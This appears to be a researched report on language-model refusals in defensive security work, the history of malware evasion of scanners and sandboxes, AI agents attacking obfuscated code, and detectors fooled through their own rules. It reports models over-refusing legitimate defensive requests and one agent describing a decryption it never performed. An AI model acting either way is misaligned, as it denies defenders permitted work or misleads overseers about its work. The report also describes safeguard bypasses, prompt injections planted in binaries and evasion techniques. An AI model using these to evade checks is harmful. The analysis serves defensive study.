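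The refusal rate was highest for system hardening, which means configuring a computer to leave attackers fewer openings. Models refused 43.8% of those requests, 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and none for log analysis. The study doesn't give the number of prompts for each task, so 43.8% could be as few as 7 out of 16. These rates are also a poor guide to newer models, since safeguards blocked two thirds of Fable's attempts to review logs.

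A program identified the refusals by searching the answers for certain phrases. It counted outright refusals, suggestions to consult a professional and vague advice. The study's 12.2% figure includes all three, though Scale Labs' own summary describes them all as outright refusals.

The program searched for phrases including "potentially malicious", so, as in Guzmán Lorenzo's test, it could have counted correct warnings as refusals. This may have inflated the refusal rate for malware analysis in particular.

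Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The program had marked 50% of them as refusals, while the researchers, by majority vote, marked 35%. The program and the majority agreed on 80% of the answers. These figures imply that the program wrongly marked 35 answers as refusals and missed 5. The researchers conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

That conclusion is doubtful for the overall rate. The program marked only 12.2% of all the answers as refusals, so the checked sample must have contained an unusually large share of them. In the full collection, unmarked answers outnumber marked ones by about seven to one, so if even a small share of them are missed refusals, they would add many to the count. Applying the sample's error rates to the whole collection gives about 12% again, so the overall rate may be about right even if many individual labels are wrong.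 However, that estimate depends heavily on five missed refusals.

### Security vocabulary and statements of permission

The researchers made a list of 11 words associated with attacks, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained at least one of these words and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. The researchers call the two groups semantically equivalent, but the groups contained different requests, so some of the gap may come from what the students were asking for.

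The percentages also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained a listed word, and that these account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have had another cause. The researchers' attempts to predict refusals support this. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, a predictor that used only the listed words and statements of permission would pick out the refused one 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. One that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning would succeed 83% of the time. The models therefore seem to react to a request's general resemblance to harmful ones, which defenders can't easily avoid.

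Some students said in their prompts that they had permission, for example by mentioning the competition or their place on the defending team. Models refused 21.8% of those prompts and 11.6% of the rest. The researchers suggest that such statements may mark a request as sensitive or resemble the false claims people make in jailbreaks.

The study also reports that refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7% after a model rewrote prompts to remove the statements of permission. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers describe rewriting prompts that models had refused. If they resubmitted only those, the rate could not have risen, and some of the fall could be due to chance. Resubmitting the same prompts unchanged would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance.

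In the published example, a student training for a competition asks for a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network. The rewritten version changes the affiliation and several other words. The request is legitimate, but the program would be equally useful to an attacker, and the model cannot check who is asking.

The highest rate in the study is 50%, for prompts with both a listed word and a statement of permission. The other percentages imply that there were only about ten of these prompts, so the 50% is very uncertain.

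In the earlier tests, describing the job as security work also made Claude Opus 4.6 refuse more often. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Opus 4.6 has no safeguard that blocks cybersecurity requests, which makes it more likely that those refusals came from the model's training.

A person can rephrase a refused request, but the researchers warn that an automated agent may fail silently and report its task as complete. If each request had an independent 12.2% chance of refusal, an agent making ten requests would be refused at least once about 73% of the time. However, they tested only single requests, and real refusals would probably cluster in certain investigations.

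It's also unclear how much the refusals hurt the students. The researchers say they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report what they found.

### When the model answers but the answer is poor

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined both how often models refuse and how good their other answers are, which refusal counts alone don't show. It compared two safety-trained open models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, with publicly released versions modified to refuse less. All the models ran without separate guardrails, so the study covers only the effects of training.

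The models searched ordinary programs for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Both versions of Gemma gave usable answers about 97% of the time when asked whether code was vulnerable, what type of flaw it had and which lines contained it. The safety-trained Qwen did so 97% to 99% of the time, slightly more often than the related Qwen model. Outright refusal was not the main reason for poor results on these tasks.

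The models were not very good at judging whether code was vulnerable. The safety-trained Gemma was right 58.4% of the time and its relative 57.2%. The safety-trained Qwen was right 55.7% of the time and its relative 56.8%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The versions with fewer refusals did better at finding the vulnerable lines, but all the scores were low. In a larger test of this task, the first line that the safety-trained Qwen picked was correct 4.1% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the version that refused less. The Gemma scores were closer, at 9.0% for the safety-trained version and 10.1% for the other.

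The two versions of Gemma differed much more when writing repairs. Li and colleagues gave each version 59 real vulnerabilities in Java programs and worded the request for each vulnerability three ways, for a total of 177 tasks per version. They checked how far each proposed repair got.

| Stage reached | Safety-trained Gemma | Version with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answer | 53 | 120 |
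| Repair applied to the program | 44 | 115 |
| Repaired program compiled | 16 | 58 |
| Known attack no longer worked | 3 | 12 |
| Passed all available tests | 2 | 6 |

Most of this gap depended on the wording of the request. With neutral wording, the safety-trained version gave 32 usable answers out of 59. It gave only 13 when the request said the work was an authorised security review, and 8 when the request used professional security terms. The other version gave usable answers to about 68% of requests, whether or not the wording was neutral.

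The code and the task stayed the same, so this is better evidence than the student prompts that security wording and statements of permission can make a model less helpful. An unusable answer wasn't necessarily a refusal, since the model might have answered without giving a working repair. But refusals or evasive answers probably account for much of the fall, which makes the paper's general conclusion about refusals less convincing for repairs than for diagnosis.

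The safety-trained version's usable answers also led to a program that compiled less often, about 30% of the time compared with 48% for the related model. Yet in tests on Python and on C and C++ that used only neutral wording, the safety-trained version gave more usable answers and slightly more successful repairs, so safety training evidently doesn't make a model worse at security work in general.

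In a separate test, adding security terms to the request also changed the type of flaw the models named in roughly three out of ten cases. This happened with both versions of Gemma, so safety training can't be the main cause. An analyst could get a different diagnosis of the same code by describing the job differently, and neither answer would look like a failure.

Triage is more like the diagnosis tasks than the repair tasks, because the model mainly reads and judges code. That suggests training alone might not cause many missing verdicts. But Li and colleagues tested flawed programs, not malware, and the modifications may have changed more than the models' willingness to answer.

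### The disagreement over strict refusals

John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which investigates spyware, argues that aggressive refusals create blind spots that attackers will exploit. Talos points out in *The safety penalty* that attackers can choose models that don't refuse them. Talos also worries about the time investigators lose to refusals.

Anthropic justifies strict filters by arguing that the same request can help a defender or an attacker. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, because a wider "safety margin" lets fewer harmful ones through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, it said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that another Claude model would answer the blocked requests.

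That average covers customers in general, so a filter can meet it and still be unusable for a particular security team, as Talos found.

Government pressure can make filters stricter. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way round its safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and described the work as routine defence. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

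A company in that position has a strong reason to accept more wrong refusals. One harmful answer can cut it off from its customers, while much of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the defender.

Another reply to Scott-Railton is that the scanner's design causes the blind spot. An analysis of the Hades comment that Schneier quotes calls it a practical trick against "naive LLM-first triage systems". A pipeline that fails closed would still hold the file if the model refused to analyze it.

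A better pipeline would reduce the risk that a refusal leads to missed malware, but it wouldn't save the time defenders lose when a model refuses. Hugging Face's staff knew that the guardrails had blocked their requests, and no system mistook the missing answers for a clean result, but the staff still had to find another model in the middle of an investigation.

The two sides partly agree. Hugging Face writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models, and Anthropic acknowledges that its filters are stricter than ideal. Cisco Talos accepts that guardrails make sense in ordinary business use, but its *Sorry, I can't help with that* objects to leaving an outside company in control of the limits on a security team's tools. They mainly disagree about who should decide when a security team's request is safe.

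*Defensive Refusal Bias* recommends that models consider a user's intent instead of reacting to the subject. This is hard from text alone, since an attacker can send the same request as a defender. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a proposal partly funded by the UK AI Security Institute, suggests judging the content of each request by weighing its defensive value against its use in an attack. Outsiders could audit the rules for judging requests, and companies could adjust them. Irregular concedes that the method may miss attackers who split a harmful job into requests that each look harmless.

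### What criminals' use of AI shows about guardrails

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) reports that guardrails gave little protection against the criminals it studied. This weakens the case for strict refusals, because they may hinder defenders while some attackers get past them.

Talos studied records that criminals had left exposed by mistake. Someone who gave up after an early refusal would have left little for Talos to find, and the study had no comparable group using models without guardrails. The study therefore can't show how many attacks the guardrails prevented or slowed down, so it doesn't show that guardrails are useless.

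The results may also differ between models. Anthropic reports that an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, each in a single message, and that the model complied with none of them. This is evidence that a strict filter can stop direct requests, though an attacker could use a less strict model.

Nick Biasini of Talos says in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people who look for vulnerabilities professionally. To judge whether a filter is worth using, its maker would need to count the attackers it stops separately from the defenders it blocks. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions combines the two.

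## The earlier contest over packing and sandboxes

Malware authors were evading analysis long before language models could refuse to perform it. They disguised their programs so that scanners wouldn't recognise them, and later wrote programs that did nothing harmful while an analyst was watching. Security companies found some way to counter each method, but doing so usually required extra machines, time or labour.

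### Signatures and packing

Antivirus programs originally relied on signatures, patterns of bytes that identify known malware. An analyst studied each new sample and chose a distinctive pattern, which the antivirus company sent to its customers' computers. Checking a file against the list took little computation, but each entry required human work.

Packing made signatures much less useful. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short piece of code that restores the original in memory when the program runs. Until then, a scanner finds mostly scrambled data. Programmers first used packers to save disk space (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021, *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*), but malware authors soon adopted them to obstruct static analysis.

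A malware author can repack the same program to get a file with different bytes, which may need a new signature. This takes very little effort because ready-made packers automate it. The free packer UPX accounted for 75% of the packed malware that Maffia and colleagues recognised.

The analysts' workload grew with the number of malware samples. *BareBox* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2011) cites a count of more than six million unique samples in the first quarter of 2011, or about 67,000 a day. Many were probably altered copies of the same programs. By 2019 the total had passed 800 million, according to VMRay's *SANS Webcast Recap Dissecting Popular Malware Evasion Techniques*, which says it is nearly impossible to write a signature by hand for each one.

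A packed program has to restore its own code before it can do anything else, so an analyst can let it run to that point and then copy the code from memory. Software can automate much of this. Malware authors responded with anti-dumping, in which the running program damages the part of its memory that copying tools use to find it. Maffia and colleagues found one form of this in 8.9% of ordinary malware from 2016 to 2020, more than any other evasive technique they counted.

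They also report anti-dumping in over 90% of packed samples. By their own totals, only 61% to 83% of packed samples use any evasive technique, so the 90% presumably refers to the evasive ones. Either way, anti-dumping is linked closely enough with packing to suggest that the packers themselves often add it, so many malware authors may have gained a defense against automated unpacking without any extra work.

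Software protectors combine packing with encryption, and some also translate a program into instructions for an invented processor, which the program imitates as it runs. Game companies use protectors against piracy, so a scanner that blocked every packed or protected program would also block legitimate products.

Maffia and colleagues recognised packers or protectors in fewer than 0.6% of their harmless programs. This low rate may make packing look like a better warning sign than it is, because the collection consisted mostly of free and open-source software, whose authors have little reason to hide the code. The researchers also warn that it underrepresents games. They recognised only well-known packers and protectors, so they would have missed any that malware authors had written themselves.

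### Running the file in a sandbox

A sandbox gets around packing because it runs the program. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018) describes automated sandboxes as a response to the growing number of samples that security companies receive. Most sandboxes use virtual machines, because one physical computer can run many of them at once and quickly return each to a clean state.

In one experiment, Maffia and colleagues ran 150 virtual machines on a server with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory, and gave each file five minutes. At that rate the server could handle at most 43,200 files a day, so running VirusTotal's two million daily samples would take about 46 such servers.

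They chose five minutes partly because their measuring tool slowed the programs down. An ordinary sandbox could run each file for two minutes, since malware executes little new code after that, and would then need about 19 servers for the same number of files. Neither estimate includes the time to reset the machines or the staff to maintain them.

Attackers exploited the sandbox's time limit. According to McAfee, early evasion attempts mostly delayed the malicious code until the sandbox had probably finished. Sandbox makers responded by shortening the delays and adjusting the clock to hide the change from the program. Some malware now measures time in other ways to detect this interference.

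### Malware that stays quiet

Analysts also use debuggers, tools that pause a running program and let them inspect it step by step. Debuggers and virtual machines leave traces that a program can look for. If malware finds these traces, it can stop or do only harmless things, and a sandbox may then detect nothing suspicious.

In 2008 Chen, Andersen and colleagues, in *Towards an Understanding of Anti-virtualization and Anti-debugging Behavior in Modern Malware*, measured how common this was. They collected 6,900 samples between September 2006 and September 2007 and ran each for two minutes on an ordinary computer, in a virtual machine, and on an ordinary computer with a debugger attached. Of the 6,222 samples whose results they could compare, 39.9% did less harm with the debugger attached than on the ordinary computer alone. Only 2.7% did less harm in the virtual machine, or about 4% if samples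 that crashed are included.

The debugger figure may be too high, because a debugger can disrupt a program that never looks for one. In another experiment, the team got a firmer minimum by putting a few false signs of debuggers and virtual machines on ordinary computers. 656 of 6,205 samples then did less harm. No debugger was present to disrupt them, so at least a tenth of the malware was probably checking for such signs.

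This experiment also tested a defence. If malware avoids computers that seem to belong to analysts, a company can make its ordinary computers look like analysts' computers. The false signs prevented 70.5% of the 5,717 network connections that the 656 samples otherwise tried to make. They added only about 15 microseconds each time a program called one of the altered system functions.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that malware could recognise the signs as false by checking more closely. The defence also does nothing against malware that doesn't check for them. *Evasive Windows Malware*, which tested the idea again in 2020, treats it as a way to limit infections, not a replacement for detection.

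Other early estimates of evasion varied widely. In their review, Maffia and colleagues cite a 2009 study that found techniques aimed at the Anubis sandbox in 0.03% of 901,294 samples. Symantec, an antivirus company, reported that 20% of samples from January 2012 to February 2014 checked for VMware, a popular brand of virtual machine. The two figures measure different things. Malware can avoid Anubis without any code that specifically targets it, so the 0.03% is a poor estimate of evasion in general.

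To get figures they could compare over several years, Maffia and colleagues built a tool that recognises 53 evasive techniques and gives the malware false answers when it would otherwise detect the tool. Without the false answers, a sample might stop after its first check and never run the others. The table shows their results by the year the malware was first seen.

| Year | Samples that ran | Evasive | Known packer | Known protector |
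|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17,094 | 32.0% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 2017 | 18,367 | 32.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 2018 | 18,852 | 29.8% | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| 2019 | 17,173 | 35.8% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 2020 | 18,306 | 40.4% | 6.2% | 2.8% |

The share of malware classed as evasive depends heavily on the definition. VMware's *2019*, a review of that year's malware, reports evasive behaviour in 90% of samples, but it counts packing and hidden windows, which Maffia and colleagues leave out of their evasive category.

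Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2022) studied 45,375 samples from a longer period, 2010 to 2019, in *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware*. They describe the growth in evasive malware over those years as slight, at 12%, but report that the techniques changed significantly. Attackers seem to have replaced old tricks with new ones more than they spread evasion to new kinds of malware.

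Most malware authors didn't put much effort into evasion either. In the study by Maffia and colleagues, the typical evasive sample used a single technique. Of the samples from advanced hacking groups, 29.6% were evasive, no higher a share than among other malware. Of 697 malware families examined, with 100 samples each, only 33 used an evasive technique in every sample. A defender who collected several samples of a family would often have found one without any known evasive technique.

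### Whether evasion gives malware away

Harmless programs do things similar to checks that seem suspicious, such as looking for a debugger. Maffia and colleagues had to drop the four most common techniques from their results because legitimate software uses them so often. One reads the position of the mouse pointer, which a program may need to open a menu in the right place. Another counts processors, which helps a program divide up its work.

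Even after this correction, 8.4% of the harmless programs counted as evasive. If a scanner examined 1,000 files, 100 of them malicious, and flagged every file that used an evasive technique, it would flag about 40 malicious files and 76 harmless ones at the 2020 rate. Evasive behavior is useful as one clue among several, but it would be a bad basis for blocking files on its own.

Inactivity in a sandbox is also ambiguous. Ozeren Hacioglu (2026), in *When Malware Does Math*, calls it a potential sign of evasion, but a file may also do nothing because it lacks a component it needs. About half the harmless programs that Maffia and colleagues tried never started, and neither did about 15% of the malware. Marking a file as harmless because it did nothing in a sandbox is the same mistake as marking it clean because an AI scanner refused to analyze it.

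Researchers got a much better signal by running the same file in several environments. If a program steals files on one computer and does nothing on another, the difference is evidence of evasion. This works even if nobody knows how the program told the two computers apart.

In *BareCloud*, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel (2014) compared how malware behaved in three kinds of sandbox and on physical computers with no monitoring software installed. Its behaviour could differ for reasons other than evasion, such as choosing file names at random or contacting a server that disappears an hour later. To rule out such causes, they ran copies of the malware at the same time, gave them consistent replies to some network requests, and compared the general kind of activity as well as the exact details.

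They first tested the method on 111 evasive and 119 non-evasive samples that they had checked by hand. At the strictest useful setting, it raised no false alarms but caught only 40.2% of the evasive samples. They then used that setting on 110,005 samples from the four months beginning in July 2013, and it flagged 5,835.

If the method missed evasive malware at the same rate in the larger collection, about 14,500 of those samples, or 13%, were evasive. This isn't an estimate for malware in general, because the researchers selected samples with particular levels of activity. They also had no independent way to check the 5,835 samples the method flagged.

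Of the flagged samples, 2,530 made lasting changes on the physical computers but not in any of the three sandboxes, so comparing only the sandboxes would have missed them. One of the sandboxes was Ether, which its designers built to be very hard to detect, but 78% of the flagged samples made no lasting changes there.

The full comparison required at least four runs per file instead of one. Kirat and colleagues reduced the number of runs by first running files in one sandbox and sending only a selection on to it. However, any evasive file left out of the selection did not get the better test.

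### More realistic machines

Sandbox developers have also tried to remove the signs that malware looks for. They can change the names of virtual devices, hide monitoring software and correct small errors in how a simulated processor behaves. The developers of Anubis kept fixing such errors. But as Kirat and colleagues note in *BareBox*, other researchers found a way to automatically generate thousands of tests that expose them, so fixing errors one at a time could hardly keep up.

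Giving malware false answers also uses computing time. The tool built by Maffia and colleagues increased the time samples took to reach a given point by an average of 115%. A company that used it on every file would need roughly twice as many machines to do the same amount of analysis.

A physical computer shows no signs of virtualization, but it takes longer to clean than a virtual machine after each infection. In 2011 *BareBox* described a way to restore a physical computer within four seconds, compared with more than 15 for an ordinary restart. Tests of the method used 42 samples from seven malware families known to hide their malicious behaviour in virtual machines, and all 42 showed that behaviour.

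The faster reset increases capacity only slightly. If each run takes two minutes, one computer could process about 640 files a day with a 15-second restart and about 700 with a four-second reset. The number of computers is the bigger expense. Maffia and colleagues ran 150 samples at once on a single server, while a company using physical computers would need 150 of them to do the same.

Defenders also had to choose how much to observe. *BareBox* kept monitoring software on the computer, where malware with deep enough access could find it. Kirat and colleagues left such software out of *BareCloud*, so they could record only network traffic and lasting changes to the disk. These records were enough to show that a sample was evasive, but often too little to explain how it worked.

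Analysis on physical machines became a commercial product. Joe Security's *APT28* (2018) describes using real laptops and desktops to study malware linked to a well-known spying group. The sample contained nine evasion tricks. Physical machines helped only against tricks that detect virtual machines. A physical computer in a laboratory still has no real user, and *BareCloud* could not speed up malware that waited.

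Attackers therefore began to look for signs of ordinary use. Kirat and colleagues had already put saved passwords, browser history and documents on their machines. In 2017 *Spotless Sandboxes* pointed out that malware could look for wear and tear, the traces that build up as somebody uses a computer for months. MATCHBOIL's check for a recent Windows installation is a simple version of this.

Malware can also check whether a person is using the computer. LummaC2, a program that steals passwords, uses trigonometry to judge whether a person is moving the mouse, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Digital Parasite” Warning as Attackers Favor Stealth for Extortion*. Sandbox developers can imitate mouse movements, but they have to make the imitation convincing. Each new check creates more work for defenders, while attackers can copy a published one with almost no effort.

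### Why fewer attackers avoid virtual machines

Chen and colleagues predicted in 2008 that malware would gain less from detecting virtual machines as more organisations used them for everyday work. Results from Maffia and colleagues support this prediction. In 2016 and 2017, the most common check for a virtual machine looked for one manufacturer's network hardware. That check fell to eighth among all techniques in 2018 and out of the top 20 by 2020. Checks for virtual machines became less common overall, while checks for debuggers became more common.

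The likely reason is that companies had moved many of their servers onto virtual machines. Suppose malware reaches 1,000 computers and stops whenever it detects a virtual machine. If ten of the computers are virtual, the attacker loses 1% of the victims in return for avoiding most sandboxes. If 600 are virtual, the attacker loses 60%, possibly including the servers that hold the most valuable data.

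Debuggers are different because ordinary organisations rarely run their software under one. An attacker who avoids debuggers loses almost no victims, so checking for them remains worthwhile. Maffia and colleagues suggest that the growing number of skilled reverse engineers also made this check more attractive. Among malware that used several categories of evasion, 88% checked for a debugger first.

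Maffia and colleagues suggest that the spread of virtual servers may explain the decline in the checks, but they don't test this. A test could compare malware that targets servers with malware that targets home computers, where virtual machines are less common. If the explanation is right, the checks should have declined more in server malware.

They concluded that checks for virtual machines had become too rare to be worth countering. That conclusion now looks premature. eSecurity Planet's *Picus Red Report 2026 Shows Attackers Favor Stealth Over Disruption* reports that evasion of virtual machines and sandboxes rose sharply in 2025 to become the fourth most common technique in one security company's malware collection.

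The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the newer category covers more than virtual machines. It would include LummaC2's mouse test, which doesn't detect whether a computer is virtual. LummaC2 can run on an employee's virtual desktop and still avoid a sandbox where nobody touches the mouse. But the test would also stop it from running on most servers, so such a test suits malware that steals from individual users better than malware that spreads through a data centre.

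A defence can therefore work by making attackers give up more to evade it. Companies adopted virtual servers for reasons unrelated to malware, but the change made attackers give up more to hide from sandboxes, and did so more effectively than many attempts to disguise the sandboxes.

### AI agents and obfuscated programs

Sandboxes didn't remove the need to read code, and skilled people still had to do most of that work. AI agents can now do some of it. In 2026, two security companies tested whether obfuscation still protects a program against these agents.

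Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes an April 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to recover a password from a small program by static analysis, using a professional reverse-engineering tool. The researchers used an academic obfuscator to make 22 versions of the program, from one without protection to several with many layers. Two runs failed for technical reasons, which left 20.

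Opus 4.6 recovered the password from eight programs: the unprotected one, four of the six with one protection, and three of the six with two. It solved none of the seven most heavily protected programs, though it worked out part of the answer for some.

Analyzing the unprotected program took less than two minutes and cost $0.43. Elastic Security Labs reports average costs of $2.39 for a success and $4.83 for a failure, although the costs it lists for individual programs average about $2.03 and $4.43. The listed costs add up to about $69, or almost $9 for each of the eight programs solved. Failures made up more than three quarters of that total.

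The team then rebuilt six of the solved programs with the obfuscator's strongest settings. The model solved all six again, but one took 35 minutes instead of eight and cost $6.60 instead of $1.47. Another cost slightly less than before, but Elastic apparently ran each version only once, so small differences mean little.

In a one-week project, the researchers also had Opus 4.6 help them develop three new kinds of protection against itself, which they revised after watching its attempts to defeat them. The model failed against the final version of each, in attempts that took 12 to 56 minutes and cost roughly $5 to $10 each. When the researchers repeated one test without mentioning that the program hid anything, the model described only the program's harmless function.

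That last failure is the most worrying for triage, because the answer looked complete. Elastic believes a skilled human would have spotted the deception within five minutes, but reports no test with people. The team also planted prompt injections in some programs to make the model stop early or reach a wrong conclusion, but none worked. They don't say how many they tried.

Quarkslab, a company that develops software protections, ran a similar experiment after a customer said that AI had made obfuscation pointless. It gave Claude-based agents programs with hidden text and asked them to recover the text. Most sessions used Opus 4.6, and some later ones used Opus 5. Unlike the model in Elastic's test, these agents could run parts of the programs in an emulator, software that imitates another kind of processor.

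The agents took about 45 minutes on average to recover text from protected code, and Quarkslab set a limit of 80 minutes for its later tests. Quarkslab gives no overall success rate, but it reports that no agent undid a protection. When the code became too hard to read, the agents ran the useful parts and collected the result, much as analysts had turned to sandboxes when packing defeated static analysis.

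Quarkslab concludes that obfuscation still works because it makes an attack more expensive. Quarkslab sells protection, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and its customers would probably care more that the agents often got the text. The distinction also matters little for malware analysis, because a defender who learns what a program does seldom needs its original code.

The agents' reports were less reliable than the recovered text. One agent found a file containing the answers and then described a decryption it had never performed. Others claimed that Quarkslab's harmless protections were spyware or a backdoor, because the code checked for debuggers and hid its own activity. The reports sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong. A scanner that relied on them could flag a protected game as malware, the same false alarm a simple rule against packing would cause.

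Both companies used small puzzles instead of real malware, and an analyst can often identify malware without recovering every secret in it. The failures in Elastic's tests might also disappear with a newer model, a larger budget or permission to run the program. The team expects the advantage of its new protections to shrink as agents get better tools for running code.

Cost would remain a problem even if the agents always succeeded. At $0.43 a file, the cost of analyzing Elastic's unprotected program, a service as large as VirusTotal would spend about $860,000 a day. It would have to reserve agents for a small share of its files, as *BareCloud* did with physical computers, and use cheaper checks to choose those files.

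## Earlier detectors defeated through their own rules

Malware can evade analysis by packing its code to hide it, or by checking for a sandbox and hiding its behaviour there. Refusal triggers instead leave the file open to inspection and add content that provokes a response from the detector that helps the attacker. Researchers had shown that this approach could work against antivirus software and spam filters years before anyone tried it on language models.

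### A video game and Cylance's antivirus

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. Such a model can recognise previously unseen malware, and its makers promised that it would need few updates. In July 2019, Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* reported that the model was strongly biased towards a popular online game. Adding readable text from the game to malware usually made the model rate it as harmless, although the harmful code was unchanged.

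The product gave each program a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). It calculated the score from about 7,000 measurable properties of the file, called features, many of which depended on the file's text. The added text raised the score of one password-stealing tool from −852 to +999.

Skylight suspected that Cylance had once flagged the game by mistake, put it on a list of exceptions and then retrained the model to accept it. If so, the fix for false alarms had made it possible for malware to get past the detector. But Skylight later found that several other games worked just as well, so the bias probably went beyond a single exception.

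Skylight reports that the method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. In a larger test of 384 malicious files, its most effective version got 340 of them (88.5%) marked as harmless. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publicises software flaws, reports that Cylance's own tests found a 50% success rate. The two companies may have tested different malware or added different text. CERT/CC considered the attack easy at either rate.

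Finding the bias took skill, but anyone who had the text could then add it to other malware without understanding the model. Skylight had a copy of the product, including the model, so it could study the scoring and test files in private. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Skylight took about a week to do the analysis, develop the method and write the article.

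Skylight called its method a universal bypass. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that the method got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The product still caught 44 of the 384 files, so "universal" was an exaggeration. But Skylight also ran modified programs on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and nothing stopped them, so the other components evidently didn't help in those cases. Skylight doesn't say how many programs it ran.

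Skylight and Cylance also disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability. Skylight thought it wasn't and gave Cylance no warning before publishing, although SecurityWeek notes that Skylight held back some details to prevent abuse. Cylance called it a vulnerability, and so did *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Frichette later made a distinction like Skylight's about the Claude test string.

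Cylance changed the scoring on its own servers within three days and promised an update for customers' computers soon afterwards. It added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected this to stop Skylight's text and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". In September, Skylight reported that the home edition was still exposed and said it had been unable to check the fix in the business edition.

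Neither company published figures on how the repair affected missed malware or false alarms. Some of the removed features had presumably helped the model recognise harmless programs, so false alarms may have increased. Skylight's chief executive told SearchSecurity that a thorough repair would mean choosing new features, retraining the model and testing it again, which is much more work than issuing a signature.

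Skylight and CERT/CC both recommended combining machine learning with older methods such as signatures. Skylight acknowledged that antivirus companies would then have to maintain several detection systems and would lose the low running costs and infrequent updates that made a pure AI product attractive.

### A model that ignores harmless content

Microsoft had already added monotonic models to part of its antivirus in late 2018. These models count only signs that a file is malicious, so adding harmless content to malware doesn't help it evade them. Suppose an ordinary model adds five points for code that steals passwords and subtracts one for each phrase it recognizes from harmless programs. Six such phrases would bring the score below zero, but a monotonic model would ignore them and leave the score at five.

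The disadvantage of a monotonic model is that harmless features can't offset a suspicious one in a legitimate program. A password manager, for example, handles passwords much as some malware does, and a trusted company's digital signature doesn't lower its score. Avoiding false alarms on such programs requires a higher threshold for flagging, so the model misses some malware that an ordinary model would catch.

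Microsoft acknowledges that its monotonic models detect less malware overall than ordinary ones, and it runs the two kinds together. It reports that one monotonic model protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches. It gives no matching figure for false alarms, so the net benefit is unclear.

The models also run on Microsoft's servers. An attacker who wants to test a file against them has to send it to Microsoft, which can observe the attempt and respond. Skylight could run thousands of tests on Cylance's model without the company knowing.

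An attacker can still manipulate a monotonic model in the opposite direction by adding suspicious content to a harmless file, which can only raise the file's score. A malware author might do this to somebody else's data, but has no reason to do it to malware.

### Antivirus software that deletes legitimate data

Some antivirus signatures match a pattern of bytes wherever it appears, even in a file unrelated to malware. *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues, 2017) examines attacks in which an outsider gets such a pattern into a legitimate file. The scanner may then block or delete the file, although the pattern is harmless by itself.

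In 2014 the signature of an old virus turned up in the blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions. Microsoft's antivirus mistook users' copies of the record for malware and removed them. Nobody has established who put the signature there or whether it was an experiment.

Wressnegger and colleagues tested the free scanner ClamAV and four commercial products, which they don't name, on 9,969 malware samples that all five detected. The scanners gave these samples 2,994 different labels, and the researchers worked out approximate byte patterns for 1,147 of the labels (38%). They then put the patterns into harmless programs, and 784 of the patterns (68%) set off an alarm.

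The rate ranged from 95% of the patterns for ClamAV to 23% for one commercial product. Without ClamAV, the overall rate falls to 55%. The researchers concluded that the product with the lowest rate usually checks a pattern's context, so the weakness isn't inherent to signatures.

An attacker needed little inside knowledge, because the researchers worked out the patterns only from whether each scanner flagged a file, which any customer can see. They used ClamAV's public signature list only to check their results. They showed three kinds of damage, each with a different product. One scanner removed the record of an attempt to guess passwords, another deleted a user's stored email, and a third blocked a browser's cookies, so the user had to log in again. In each case the attacker had no direct access to the file that the scanner acted on.

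In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, Bar and Cohen (2023) of the security company SafeBreach found the problem in newer products. They got Microsoft Defender and a Kaspersky product to delete legitimate data, including whole databases, on servers they had not logged in to. Machine-learning products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne didn't react to the same content. That doesn't make machine learning safer in general, since Cylance's model had failed when researchers added harmless text.

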